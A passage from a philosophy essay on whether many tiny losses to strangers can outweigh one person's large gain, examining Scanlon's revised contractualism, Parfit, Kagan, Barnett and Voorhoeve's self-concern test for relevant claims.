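Even if the ten cents count, Zhang's demand for proportion may do little to protect the strangers. If we take it literally and measure everything in dollars, the woman gives up $100,000 of other people's money for an interest worth $10,000, or $10 for every dollar she has at stake. At the same rate, a stranger's ten-cent interest would justify giving up $1. Sparing him would mean giving up her $10,000, so he cannot complain that she has valued his interest disproportionately. The rate rises with the number of strangers, but a ten-cent interest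 would justify giving up $10,000 only if there were ten billion strangers, more than the population of the world. By the same calculation, the act that costs twenty strangers $5,000 each is disproportionate, since the limit for losses of that size is four strangers.

This result is extreme, and Zhang never requires exact proportion. But it shows that counting the strangers' losses does not by itself bring the limit anywhere near a million people. The limit depends just as much on the rate at which many small losses balance a large gain.

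### What Scanlon changed in 2025

Scanlon has since abandoned pairwise comparison. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, he calls his complete ban on aggregation between people a mistake. He had thought that his theory gave an answer in the rescue cases that most people reject. He now thinks that this answer also conflicts with the theory's basic idea, that we must be able to justify moral principles by taking everyone's reasons into account. A rule that lets a rescuer save the smaller number does not take everyone's reasons into account.

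He blames what he calls the strictly bilateral interpretation of reasonable rejection, on which we weigh one person's reason for rejecting a rule against only the strongest single reason on the other side. He gives this up but keeps the core of the individualist restriction, that an act is wrong only if some individual has a sufficient reason of her own to reject any rule that would permit it.

His replacement starts from the fact that one person's reasons add up. A father deciding whether to stay late to work on a paper may have several reasons to go home. For example, his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Together, these may be enough reason to go home when neither would be alone.

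Suppose one swimmer on a rock wants to reject a rule that lets a rescuer save five others instead of him. If he is reasonable, he must consider how rejecting it would affect each of the five. Their reasons to live are then also reasons for him not to reject the rule, and they add up in the same way as the father's. One of the five reasons balances his own, and the other four have nothing to balance them, so he cannot reasonably reject the rule.

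This shows only that the rescuer may save the larger group. It is harder to show that the rescuer must. Scanlon imagines W, X, Y and Z on one rock and A, B and C on another, and asks whether W could reject a rule that lets the rescuer save the three. The reasons that A, B and C have to live all count against rejecting it, and they add up. The individualist restriction prevents W from adding the reasons of X, Y and Z to his objection, because they are not his own. Scanlon accepts that reasons against rejecting a rule add up while reasons for rejecting it do not.

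If nothing else counted, the three reasons of A, B and C would outweigh W's one. But rejecting the rule would also save X, Y and Z, and a fair estimate of the loss from rejecting it has to include that. Their reasons balance those of A, B and C one for one, so there is no longer a net loss to set against W's own reason to live, which is now sufficient for him to reject the rule. The presence of X, Y and Z does not strengthen W's objection, but it reduces the loss from acting on it. The same argument applies to X, Y and Z, so a rescuer who saves the three wrongs each of the four.

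So far every reason has been of the same kind. When the stakes are unequal, someone has to decide how many cases of paraplegia, for instance, can balance one death. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to decide this.

Scanlon now thinks that he should have handled the transmitter room case by asking when many lesser reasons can balance a weightier one, instead of forbidding addition. Reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and he has no general account of relevance either. But he is sure that relevance depends on the decision someone has to make and how the people concerned are related, as well as on how serious the harms are compared with each other.

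Scanlon rereads the Jones case with this in mind. The station has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it, so they have a claim based on that assurance as well as on their wish to enjoy the game. But Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to disappoint them, so the station is no longer obliged to show the match, and the viewers have no claims based on its assurance left to add up. Scanlon thinks the same holds if nobody has promised them anything and only their enjoyment is at stake, because we do not have to consider a stranger's momentary enjoyment when another person is in great pain.

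By contrast, viewers' interests and the number of people watching do matter when the station schedules routine maintenance, and it has to choose a time that keeps the interruption small.

### The basic case after the revision

Scanlon does not discuss a person who imposes tiny costs for her own gain. The following steps are an inference from what he says about the swimmers.

1. Consider a rule that permits the woman's act, and one stranger who wants to reject it. His own reason is that he would lose ten cents, and the other 999,999 strangers' losses do not make it any stronger.
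2. The woman's $10,000 is a reason against rejecting the rule. Taken alone, it easily defeats his ten cents, which was the end of the matter on the original theory.
3. Rejecting the rule would also save each of the other 999,999 strangers ten cents. If their reasons are relevant, they lower the cost of rejection.
4. If there are enough of them to balance her $10,000, nothing is left to set against his own ten cents, which becomes a sufficient reason to reject the rule.
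5. Every other stranger is in the same position. If this holds for any rule that would permit the act, then the act is wrong, and she wrongs all of them.

The verdict therefore depends on whether the ten-cent reasons are relevant and on how many of them balance her gain.

| Ten-cent losses needed to balance her $10,000 | Most strangers on whom she may impose the cost | Verdict with a million strangers |
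|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | Wrong |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | Wrong |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Permissible |
| No number is enough, or the losses are irrelevant | No limit | Permissible |

Judged by size alone, ten cents seems irrelevant to $10,000. The transmitter room doesn't confirm this, because there Jones's great pain makes the viewers' interests irrelevant, and the woman is not in pain. Her case is closer to scheduling maintenance. Suppose the station could save $10,000 by doing repairs during the match instead of overnight. If the viewers' interests and numbers matter to the ordinary timetable, they presumably matter here, although each viewer loses very little. This is a reason to think the strangers' losses count too. The analogy is imperfect because the woman, unlike the station, has made no promise to the people affected. It fits best when she takes something that belongs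 to them, such as their electricity, and less well when her delivery vans merely slow them down.

Scanlon concedes that relevance is, broadly, a moral question. He meant contractualism to explain right and wrong through individuals' reasons, so it would be a weakness if we had to know what people owe each other before we could say which reasons count. He sees no circularity as long as the theory itself can settle questions of relevance. He thinks it does so for Jones, but allows that it may not in general. In the basic case, the woman and the strangers could agree on everything except relevance, and the theory would not settle their disagreement.

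If the losses are relevant, we next need to know at what rate they balance her gain. Dollar for dollar, the losses of 100,000 strangers are enough. That is the strict consequentialist's limit, and it leaves her no permission to favour herself. A contractualist can't simply raise the limit with a multiplier like Scheffler's, because under contractualism similar reasons are equally important, whoever has them.

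Scanlon makes room for people to favour themselves by counting the effects of living under a rule among the possible objections to it. One such objection is that a rule takes away what Mill called security, the assurance that others will not interfere with certain parts of one's life or make certain demands. In an example of Parfit's, Grey could give White an organ that would add many years to White's life and take only a few from his own. Most people think that Grey may keep it. Scanlon explains this by noting that if people had to surrender an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, nobody could count on keeping one, including White after the transplant. This weakens White's reason to reject a rule that lets Grey keep his organ. Scanlon thinks the remaining reason is insufficient, though he admits that others may disagree.

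In the basic case, security could support either side. The woman, like everyone else, has reason to want to earn a living without answering for every trivial burden this puts on others, which supports letting her run her delivery vans even when the total delay is worth somewhat more than her profit. But the strangers have reason to want an assurance that nobody will help herself to their electricity, and this reason is stronger than their wish to keep ten cents. It could defeat the computer scheme even if there were far fewer victims. Scanlon holds that such reasons must be weighed for everyone who would live under a rule, both as possible gainers and as possible losers. Under a rule that permits making $10,000 by costing a million others ten cents each, anyone might one day have that chance, but they would also lose ten cents every time someone else took it.

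## Many people who each take one minute from everyone

If a rule permits the woman's act, the strangers' loss depends on how many other people get the chance to use the rule.

In a passage that Scanlon quotes from the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit describes very many people who pollute air, food or water. Each act of pollution costs each of the others less than ten cents or shortens each of their lives by less than a minute. One such act may seem not to matter, but "when many people act in such ways, these small effects add up." Each victim ends up with a large loss, so even someone who refuses to add up different people's losses can see that something has gone wrong.

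### A year for oneself, a minute from everyone else

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argues against the claim, which many people find plausible, that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people one more minute each. He imagines a community of just over a million people who face this choice once for each member. Each time, that member gets the year and everyone else forgoes a minute. A year contains about half a million minutes, so each member gains half a million minutes and forgoes a million. They all live about a year less than if the community had always chosen the minutes.

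These people are handing out benefits, but the same arithmetic applies to people who favour themselves. Suppose each of a million people can add a year, or 525,600 minutes, to her own life by taking one minute from each of the others. If everyone does this once, each person loses 999,999 minutes, for a net loss of 474,399 minutes, or about 329 days. Yet each of them gains by doing it whatever the others do, since her own act takes nothing from her.

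The basic case is a community of 1,000,001 people, each of whom can impose the ten-cent cost on a million others. The table shows the result when different numbers of people each act once.

| People who act | Loss to someone who does not act | Result for someone who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | Gains $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | Gains about $9,900 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | Gains about $9,000 |
| 50,000 | $5,000 | Gains about $5,000 |
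| 100,001 | About $10,000 | Breaks even |
| 1,000,001 | Nobody is in this position | Loses $90,000 |

Once more than 100,001 people act, everyone is worse off than if nobody had acted.

It is less clear what this tells us about one act. Taking fifty painkillers in an hour may kill someone, but it does not follow that she should not take one. The aggregationist can answer that the fiftieth painkiller is dangerous only after the other forty-nine. Ten-cent losses do not interact in this way in the basic case, where every dollar matters equally. Each act does the same harm and brings the same gain, so if the whole series is wrong, it is hard to see why the first act should be permissible and the last one wrong.

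A defender of the largest-cost limit may reply that a person's complaint depends on how much she has already lost. Someone who has lost ten cents has no serious complaint, but someone who has lost $9,000 and is about to lose more may have one. On this view, early acts are permissible and later ones are wrong, although their effects are the same. This view is coherent, but it turns the permission into a quota, and someone has to decide who gets a share.

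### Judging a rule by its effect on each life

Contractualists need no quota, because they judge rules instead of separate acts. Scanlon lets a victim add up all the small losses that many different agents would impose on her under a given rule. This is intrapersonal aggregation, because all the losses are her own.

On this reply, the rule that lets everyone take a year is unjustified, since everyone would end up with less life. In the basic case, the practice becomes unjustified well before it harms the people who take part. Suppose 50,001 people act. A bystander who never acts loses $5,000.10. Each person who acts gains $10,000 but loses $5,000 to the others, for a net gain of only $5,000. The bystander loses more from the rule than anyone gains, so pairwise comparison favours him.

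The burdens of a ban also add up. Scanlon mentions Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child with little sacrifice. For someone who often walked past a pond where children played unsupervised, a duty to rescue them could become very burdensome. Similarly, a ban on imposing small costs for profit takes more from the woman if she has twenty chances to make $10,000 than if she has one. But if everyone has twenty chances, the strangers' losses are also twenty times as large, and the permission can still be rejected once 50,001 people use it. The calculation changes only if some people have many more chances than others.

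We also should not assume that everyone who accepts a permission will use it. Scanlon gives the example of driving through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning. If everyone tried to do this, nobody would get through. But it does no harm for everyone to accept habit or amusement as a good enough reason to do it, because few people want to.

This matters to anyone who believes in a permission to favour oneself. If all 1,000,001 people use the rule, each ends up worse off whenever an act costs others more in total than the agent gains, which is the same limit that strict consequentialism sets. So if we tested the permission by supposing that everyone used it, nobody in a community like this could ever favour herself at a greater cost to others. If we instead ask how many people would really use it, we can allow some self-interest, but less as the opportunity becomes more common.

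### When hardly anyone has the power

Now suppose that no one but the woman will ever be able to do this kind of thing. A rule that permits her act then costs each stranger only ten cents over his whole life, so his complaint against the rule is the same as his complaint against the act.

The reply is weak even when thousands of people have the power. If 10,000 members of the community use it once each, together they gain $100 million and impose costs of $1 billion. But each bystander loses only $1,000, while each person who acts still gains about $9,000. Pairwise comparison therefore favours the people who act and gives no grounds for rejecting the rule.

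In one of the last talks of his life, Parfit gave an example with pain instead of money. In one case, each of a million people can escape an hour of pain by causing someone else a day of it, which is clearly wrong. In the other, each can escape the hour by causing a millionth of a day of pain, less than a tenth of a second, to each of a million other people. If all of them do this, they save themselves a million hours of pain and cause the others a million days, even though each person's act seems harmless.

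A contractualist can agree that this is wrong, because each victim suffers for a day so that others can each avoid an hour. But a victim suffers for more than an hour only if at least 41,667 people act. If just one person does, he still causes a day of pain in total, 24 times what he escapes. Scheffler's formula would permit this only if M were at least 23. The largest-cost limit permits it, because he causes nobody even a tenth of a second of pain.

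Parfit offers a principle that explains what is wrong when everyone acts. He claims that if people bear the same burdens in two situations, it makes no difference to how bad the situations are whether one person burdens one other or each of many people burdens each of many others. This seems right, but it does not cover someone who acts alone. If only one person acts, nobody suffers for a day, so the burdens are not the same as when one person causes another a day of pain.

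One way to rescue the contractualist reply is to describe the rule more broadly. Perhaps only the woman can use a million strangers' computers at once, but plenty of people can impose tiny costs for profit in other ways, such as noisy deliveries or badly parked vans. If the rule is that profit justifies imposing a trivial cost on anyone, strangers will bear such costs repeatedly. A narrower rule, which permits trivial costs only when hardly anyone else can use the same method, has the same problem, because 100,000 people might each have their own method and together cost each stranger $10,000. What matters is how many such costs a person bears in a lifetime, however unusual each method is. Few people in real life could therefore excuse themselves by saying that what they do is rare. This argument doesn't apply to the basic case, though, because it has no other schemes to add.

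Another way is to suppose that nobody knows who will have the power. Each member of the community then has about a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $10,000, which is worth about one cent, and will almost certainly lose ten cents. So everyone has a reason to prefer a ban, but only a nine-cent reason. It is also unclear whether a self-interested person must prefer the ban, since many people buy lottery tickets at poor odds. Scanlon warns against inferring too much from such choices. A person may reasonably choose either way for herself, but when she rejects a rule she also removes an option that others might reasonably prefer. In any case, the woman already knows that she has the power.

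So if her act is wrong only because of the total cost, judging rules by their general acceptance does not explain why it is wrong. To explain it, a contractualist would have to add up the strangers' reasons, as Scanlon now does when he thinks those reasons are relevant.

### Breaking a practice, or failing to start one

Scanlon now thinks he overlooked that in most cases where small losses pile up on each victim, such as pollution, the wrong depends on a convention. Breaking an established norm on climate change or ozone depletion, he says, usually has only trivial consequences. It is wrong because it breaks a norm that people need, not because of those consequences. People need the norm because losses accumulate in each life.

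He had already stated the general rule in 1998 as the Principle of Established Practices. It applies when people need some practice to avoid a result that each has strong reason not to want, and they widely accept one that does this without being unfair or unnecessarily burdensome. It is then wrong not to comply, because the practice protects each person from something serious, and so anyone could reject a rule that permits breaches.

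The principle does not cover every kind of wrong. Each of us has reason to want a particular neighbour not to hit us, whatever other people do, and hitting would be wrong even if no norm forbade it. We also want privacy whether or not there is a convention, but we need conventions to settle what counts as an intrusion, and Scanlon thinks some intrusions are wrong simply because they violate such norms.

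This account makes sense of the familiar objection "What if everybody did that?" Following Liam Murphy, Scanlon points out that anyone who asks this assumes that some people are holding back because they see the trouble it would cause. The objection applies to a fisherman who exceeds his village's agreed catch limit, since his neighbours are giving up fish to keep the lake stocked, but not to the person who drives through Harvard Square at dawn, because nobody is staying at home for the sake of the traffic.

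Often there is no established norm. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes fishermen on a large lake who do not limit their catches. Each catches more by fishing freely but reduces the total catch by much more than he gains. Because he affects each of the others only trivially, he thinks he is doing nothing wrong. After a few seasons none of them can feed their families.

On Scanlon's account, a fisherman who secretly cuts his own catch must also do something to get a limit established, such as telling the others that they need one and making clear that he would keep to it, perhaps by openly doing so. If several limits would work and nobody follows any of them, Scanlon thinks that quietly following one is no better than doing nothing. He compares the duty to help establish a limit to Kant's imperfect duties, which require people to take some steps but do not specify which ones or how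 much they must give up.

I think this undervalues quiet restraint when costs simply add up. The fisherman who holds back leaves the others more fish than he gives up, whether or not they follow him. If the woman quietly forgoes her $10,000, the strangers keep $100,000. Her act has trivial consequences only if we look at each stranger separately, which an aggregationist refuses to do.

Flying is a good test of this disagreement. According to Spiekermann's *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014), a flight from London to New York causes about a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions and does between ten and a hundred dollars of damage. Shared among everyone alive, that is at most about a millionth of a cent each. Someone who adds up the losses will count the flight as costing others tens of dollars, and may permit it if it is worth more than that to the passenger. On Scanlon's account,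 the answer depends on whether there is an accepted norm against such flights. If there isn't, the passenger's main failing may be that she does nothing to help create one.

The woman who acts alone does not seem to breach the Principle of Established Practices by causing ten-cent losses. Nobody has strong reason to want to avoid losing ten cents once, so nobody needs a practice to prevent it, and she has no duty to help start one. Her computer scheme does breach the accepted norm against using other people's computers without asking, even if she uses only one machine, because that norm protects everyone from much worse than a small electricity bill. Her delivery vans breach no such norm as long as the drivers obey the rules of the road, and neither verdict depends on the $100,000 total.

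### Costs that nobody notices

Some people would object that a cost too small to notice is not a cost. This objection is weak when the cost is lost money or lost life. A stranger who never reads his electricity bill still has ten cents less to spend, and someone whose life is shortened still loses that time, even if nobody finds out. The objection is much stronger when the cost is supposed to be pain.

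Parfit's best-known example is the Harmless Torturers. Originally, each of a thousand torturers had one victim and turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made the pain noticeably worse, but by the end it was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

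Almost everyone agrees that the torturers still act wrongly. As with the commuter who drives to work, we can explain this either by the total harm each of them does or by the harm they do together. Only the first explanation could apply to someone who acts alone.

Parfit changed his mind twice about which explanation to prefer. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a Single Torturer who comes to work alone on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He turns each switch once and nobody notices. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he recommended the explanation that appeals to the group. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew that advice and argued that we never need to appeal to what groups do. In the late talk, he again defended the appeal to groups because it was less counterintuitive, though he still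 thought it important that we can appeal to the effects of each act.

The 1988 paper has the better argument about people who act alone. Parfit replaces the torturer with an innocent nephew, whose uncle offers him a turn on the machines during a holiday. The machines are already half primed. The uncle says lightning did it, but he may be lying, and other torturers may have pressed their buttons that morning. The victims feel the same either way, and Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is the same too. I agree, because it would be strange if the nephew had to find out what primed the machines before he could know whether he was doing wrong.

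The argument assumes that one press does some harm, which many philosophers deny. Spiekermann shows that the following four claims, each of them plausible, cannot all be true:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, given what everyone else does.
- An act is wrong only if we can expect someone to experience harm as a result.
- Sometimes many acts together cause harm that people feel, although no single act changes what anyone feels.
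- Anyone who contributes to causing such harm acts wrongly.

Spiekermann proposes that an act can be wrong because of its own consequences or because of what it might cause together with other possible acts. This implies that the Harmless Torturers act wrongly, but it seems to excuse a nephew who knows that nobody else will press the button.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) denies that a series of harmless acts can add up to a harmful one. He first considers cases where an act has a small chance of triggering a large harm, such as buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. The same reasoning applies to the basic case. Suppose the power company rounds bills to whole dollars, so that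 ten cents of extra electricity adds a dollar to one stranger's bill in ten and nothing to the rest. About 100,000 strangers then lose a dollar each, and the total is still about $100,000.

Kagan finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without feeling worse. According to Spiekermann, he concludes that a long series of small increases must somewhere cross a threshold at which the victim feels the difference, so each torturer risks being the one who crosses it. One argument for this is that if the victim would report no pain at the start and agony at the end, his answer must change at some switch. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, reports two objections that Julia Nefsky made to arguments of this kind. The first is that a change in what someone says may not match a change in what he feels. The second is that, if we leave out what he says, the argument depends on the assumption that there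 cannot be vague boundaries, although many people think that no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not.

Barnett's own argument avoids both problems. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase with 10,000 steps, one traveller and one canteen to each step. The canteen on step 1 contains one drop of water, the canteen on step 2 two drops, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top. If one drop can never affect anyone's suffering, nobody is worse off after the move and she is much better off, so there is less suffering in total. But there is still one traveller on each step, so if the travellers are all alike, the total cannot have changed.

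If they keep going, all the travellers are back where they started after 10,000 moves, although each move was supposed to reduce their suffering. So some single drops must make a difference. Perhaps not every drop does, but nobody can tell which ones do, so Kagan's reasoning about the butcher applies. The nephew should expect to cause as much pain by pressing the button as any of the torturers does.

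Even if tiny effects are real, they might matter less when many people share them than when one person bears them all. Barnett treats this as a separate question and leaves it open. His staircase raises a problem for the view that the largest individual cost limits the permission. Suppose the staircase has an extra step at the bottom with an empty canteen, and the traveller there may send herself to the top because she gains a pint while each of the others loses only a drop. The next traveller to reach the bottom may then do the same.

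Suppose also that each move spills a drop from every canteen. Each of the other travellers then loses at most two drops per move. Until the canteens are nearly empty, that loss is trivial compared with what the traveller going to the top gains. After 10,000 moves, no water is left. If only one traveller ever gets a turn, she gains almost a pint and nobody else loses more than two drops.

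## A finger or a life: limited aggregation and permitted self-concern

A defender of limited aggregation can say that two drops of water are too little, next to a pint, for anyone to add them up. The answer depends on an account of how little is too little. Voorhoeve offered one in 2014 with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped.
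2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder stands to gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Suppose a health manager can spend a fixed budget either on saving one young adult from fatal appendicitis or on sparing many other people a lesser harm. If the lesser harm is paraplegia, each person's claim is weaker than the dying person's but still relevant, so the manager adds the claims together and must prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. If the lesser harm is a mild headache lasting a day, the claims are irrelevant, and she must save the life even if she could cure billions of headaches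 instead.

The clauses alone do not place paraplegia and headaches on opposite sides of the line, because "strong enough" in the fourth clause is too vague.

### What a person may do for herself

Voorhoeve decides which weaker claims are relevant by asking how far people may favour themselves. He imagines that someone with a weaker claim must alone choose between satisfying it and satisfying the strongest claim on the other side. She has as much concern for herself as morality permits, and no more concern for strangers than it requires. Her claim is relevant if she may then put it first, and otherwise irrelevant.

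Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a man who can use his own resources either to prevent himself from becoming paraplegic or to cure a stranger's terminal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but he may prevent his own paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. He may not cure his own headache and let the stranger die, so headaches are irrelevant to death.

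Scheffler starts with the total and asks how far a person may depart from the best outcome for her own sake, whereas Voorhoeve uses what people may do for their own sake to decide which losses belong in the total.

Voorhoeve thinks a health manager should care how much self-concern her patients are allowed, even though she is not ill herself. His reason is easiest to see in a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. As he explains in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Kamm thinks that each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save someone's life, and that this is why no number of sore throats can outweigh a life. Voorhoeve adds that everyone involved should then agree to save the life, because each person with a sore throat, comparing her loss with the dying person's, has to admit that the dying person comes first. A manager who cured the sore throats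 instead would be overriding a unanimous verdict.

No such verdict follows if each of the many would lose an arm. Each may put her arm before a stranger's life, and the stranger may put his life before her arm. Voorhoeve thinks it is then acceptable to settle the conflict by doing the most good, which depends on how many people would lose an arm.

John Halstead objects that anyone can adjust two conflicting theories until they fit our intuitions, and that this does not justify the result. Voorhoeve replies that principles and judgments about cases support each other, and that we already recognise a line between claims a person may press and claims she may not. The reply matters because other defenders of relevance offer less support for the idea. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, is not certain that anything except "unshakeable intuitions" supports it.

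### Ten cents against $10,000

To apply the test to the basic case, suppose one stranger could give up ten cents to spare someone else a $10,000 loss. Almost everyone would say that he must. If he must, his claim is irrelevant, and so are a million claims like it. The woman may then go ahead however many strangers there are, as she may under the largest-cost limit.

However, the woman stands to gain $10,000, not to lose it. This difference is irrelevant under Voorhoeve's third clause, which depends only on how much better off a person would be and where she would start from, but it matters to our views about what strangers owe each other. A man who won't give up ten cents to save someone's savings acts badly. If he won't give it up so that a comfortable stranger can have a windfall, he is mean, but it is less clear that he does wrong. The verdict therefore depends on whether he is within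 his rights to refuse. If he is, his claim is relevant, and so are the other 999,999. Their combined $100,000 then outweighs her $10,000, and the act is wrong.

The ten cents are more likely to count when the woman gains less. Few people would insist that a man must give up ten cents to spare a stranger a $5 loss. Suppose he may keep his ten cents unless the other person has more than a hundred times as much at stake. The ten-cent losses then count against any gain of up to $10, and under the fifth clause they offset the gain dollar for dollar.

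| Her gain | Does a ten-cent loss count? | Most strangers on whom she may impose it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Yes | 50 |
| $10 | Yes | 100 |
| $11 | No | No limit |
| $10,000 | No | No limit |

One more dollar of profit raises the limit from a hundred people to everyone alive. Moving the threshold does not remove this jump. If the stranger must give way only when the other person has a thousand times as much at stake, the limit rises to a thousand people and then disappears.

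This pattern makes sense for a rescuer, since the worse Jones's pain in the transmitter room, the less anyone should worry about the viewers. It makes much less sense for someone trying to make money, because she can often choose the size of her gain. Suppose a scheme earns her $5 and costs each of sixty strangers ten cents. The strangers lose $6 in total, so the scheme is wrong. A single scheme two thousand times as large earns her $10,000 and costs each of 120,000 strangers ten cents. They lose $12,000 in total, but this scheme is permissible, although each victim loses as much as before and there are far more of them.

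One way to avoid the jump is to stop measuring claims against their strongest rival. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim 2024) defends a version of limited aggregation with a fixed threshold. If losses below a fixed threshold never added up, ten cents would be on the same side of it whether the woman gained $5 or $10,000. But a threshold above ten cents would let her cost a million people a total of $100,000 to gain $5, and a threshold below ten cents would let their losses add up against anything, including a life.

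### A rescuer's rule used for oneself

Voorhoeve discusses only public action against naturally occurring harms, whereas the woman is one of the claimants and causes the losses herself.

The five clauses alone give her no permission to favour herself. If she stands to gain $5 and the ten-cent losses count, she may impose them on at most fifty strangers, which is the strict consequentialist's limit. To impose them on more, she would also need something like Scheffler's multiplier. If the losses do not count, she needs no such permission, because a neutral official would have to take her side.

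That second result is hard to accept where only money is at stake. Suppose a treasury has $100,000 left over. An official can refund ten cents to each of a million taxpayers or give $10,000 to one citizen, in which case the rest is lost. If ten cents is irrelevant to $10,000, the official must give the $10,000 to the one citizen, even though the refunds would leave people $90,000 better off in total. Many people would think this a strange duty, even if they agree that nobody may let a man die to cure headaches.

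A different difficulty is that she causes the losses. A man may have a duty to give ten cents to spare someone a $10,000 loss, but it does not follow that she may take it from him. In the scheme that runs on other people's computers, we could ask whether a stranger may block the software, even if that cost her the whole $10,000. Surely he may, since it is his computer and she only wants a profit. On this version of the test his ten cents count, and so do everyone else's. The drivers her delivery vans slow down can't make the same argument, because none of them has a right to an empty road.

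An objection from Zhang shows that whether a stranger may appeal to his rights here depends on how we read the test. Suppose A has solemnly promised to save B's life if it is ever in danger, even if that means losing both her arms. If we must choose between saving A's arms and saving B's life, A's promise forbids her to put her arms first. By the self-concern test, her arms would then be irrelevant to our choice, and so would the arms of any number of people who had made the same promise. Zhang thinks this is clearly false. The promise changes what A may do, but it does not make her arms matter less to anyone else.

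The wording of the 2014 paper gives Voorhoeve an answer. The test is what someone could do if her only constraint were the minimum concern she must have for the stranger. A's promise is a further constraint, so we should set it aside, and then her arms count. But if we set promises aside because they have nothing to do with how bad a loss is, it is hard to see why we should keep property rights in. Without them, the computer owner is just a man with ten cents at stake facing a woman with $10,000 at stake, and we are back at the first version of the test. Answering Zhang this way therefore makes the test less useful to the strangers.

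Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, doubts that self-concern can explain relevance for a neutral official. He appeals to Parfit's point that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander may not make that choice for him. Under Voorhoeve's principle, too, an official should save one life rather than one arm, so the disagreement is about why the man's special reason to save his arm should affect whether the official may add the loss of his arm to other people's losses.

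Schönherr's other argument is more damaging. It is wrong to cure your own headache instead of saving a stranger's life. This shows that your claim is weaker than the stranger's, but not that it has no weight. It might deserve weight in proportion to its size. You could, for instance, toss a coin so heavily biased that the stranger would almost certainly survive. If we reply that even this would be wrong because the headache is irrelevant, we are assuming what the test was supposed to explain. The same holds for a claim to ten cents. If each stranger's claim had weight in proportion to its size, the million claims together would outweigh the woman's, as the aggregationist says.

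### Self-concern and aggregation

Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that the test implies a "spurious correlation between favoring aggregation and egoism." We can see where the correlation comes from by applying Scheffler's multiplier M to each stranger. If a stranger may give their own interests M times extra weight, they may keep a sum of money unless the other person has more than 1 + M times as much at stake. The higher M is, the smaller the losses that pass the test.

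| M | Smallest loss that counts against a $10,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $2,000 |
| 9 | $1,000 |
| 99 | $100 |
| 99,999 | $0.10 |

On this view, someone who thinks that people may never favour themselves (M is 0) can count only losses at least as large as the gain, while someone who thinks they may do so without limit must count every loss, however small. But a utilitarian rejects all self-favouring and still adds up all gains and losses, and whatever is wrong with utilitarianism, these two beliefs are consistent.

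Voorhoeve can reply that the test concerns how much self-concern morality actually permits, so it implies nothing about selfish people's opinions. But Brown's objection can be restated. Suppose we became convinced that people must sacrifice more for strangers than we had thought, perhaps a hand as well as a finger. By the test, we should then also conclude that a million people's hands count for nothing against one life. But having to sacrifice more for others is no reason to think that their hands matter less.

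The correlation has a surprising effect when the woman relies on the same permission as the strangers. Suppose we leave irrelevant losses out of the sum and then let her give her own gain M times extra weight against the rest. If M is below 99,999, the ten-cent losses do not count, so she may go ahead. If M is 99,999, they count, but she may impose them on up to ten billion people. The basic case is therefore permissible whatever M is, because the strangers' losses are either left out or outweighed.

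Her gain has to be much smaller before the losses can make her act wrong. If she gains $5, it is wrong for her to cost a million people ten cents each only if M is at least 49 and below 19,999. With M at 4, which looked like a fairly strict limit when all losses counted, she may take $100,000 from a million strangers to make $5. A defender of the test would probably deny that the same multiplier applies to every choice, and would say that people have a good deal of freedom to favour themselves when only small sums are involved. The ten cents would then count against $5, as they seem to, but this still would not protect the strangers when she gains $10,000.

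### The finger

Kamm accepts that if a person must bear a loss to save a life, no number of such losses can outweigh the life. But she rejects the other half of the test, that if a person may refuse to bear a loss to save a life, enough such losses can outweigh it. Schönherr reports that Kamm, much like Parfit, thinks an arm may matter as much as a stranger's life to the person whose arm it is, but not to someone distributing resources.

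According to Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, both Kamm and Victor Tadros have used judgments like these against Voorhoeve: a person may keep her finger even if giving it up would save a stranger's life, but an official may not let someone die to save any number of other people's fingers. Anyone who accepts both judgments must give up the self-concern test, or at least the half that Kamm rejects. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes Voorhoeve as holding that fingers are irrelevant to a life because nobody may prefer her own finger to another person's life, which rules out the first judgment.

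Kamm holds that in some contexts curing even 10,000 people of paraplegia cannot outweigh saving one life, although a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger. Voorhoeve replies that it would be absurd for Britain's National Health Service to have to save the one person instead. The objection seems right about paraplegia, but it does not settle the case of fingers, where Kamm's judgment is much easier to accept.

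Tadros takes it as morally basic that a much stronger claim can deprive a weaker one of its force, just as it is basic that some facts give us duties at all. This avoids Brown's objection because it doesn't connect relevance to self-sacrifice. But it leaves us with only intuition to judge whether a $10,000 claim deprives a ten-cent claim of its force.

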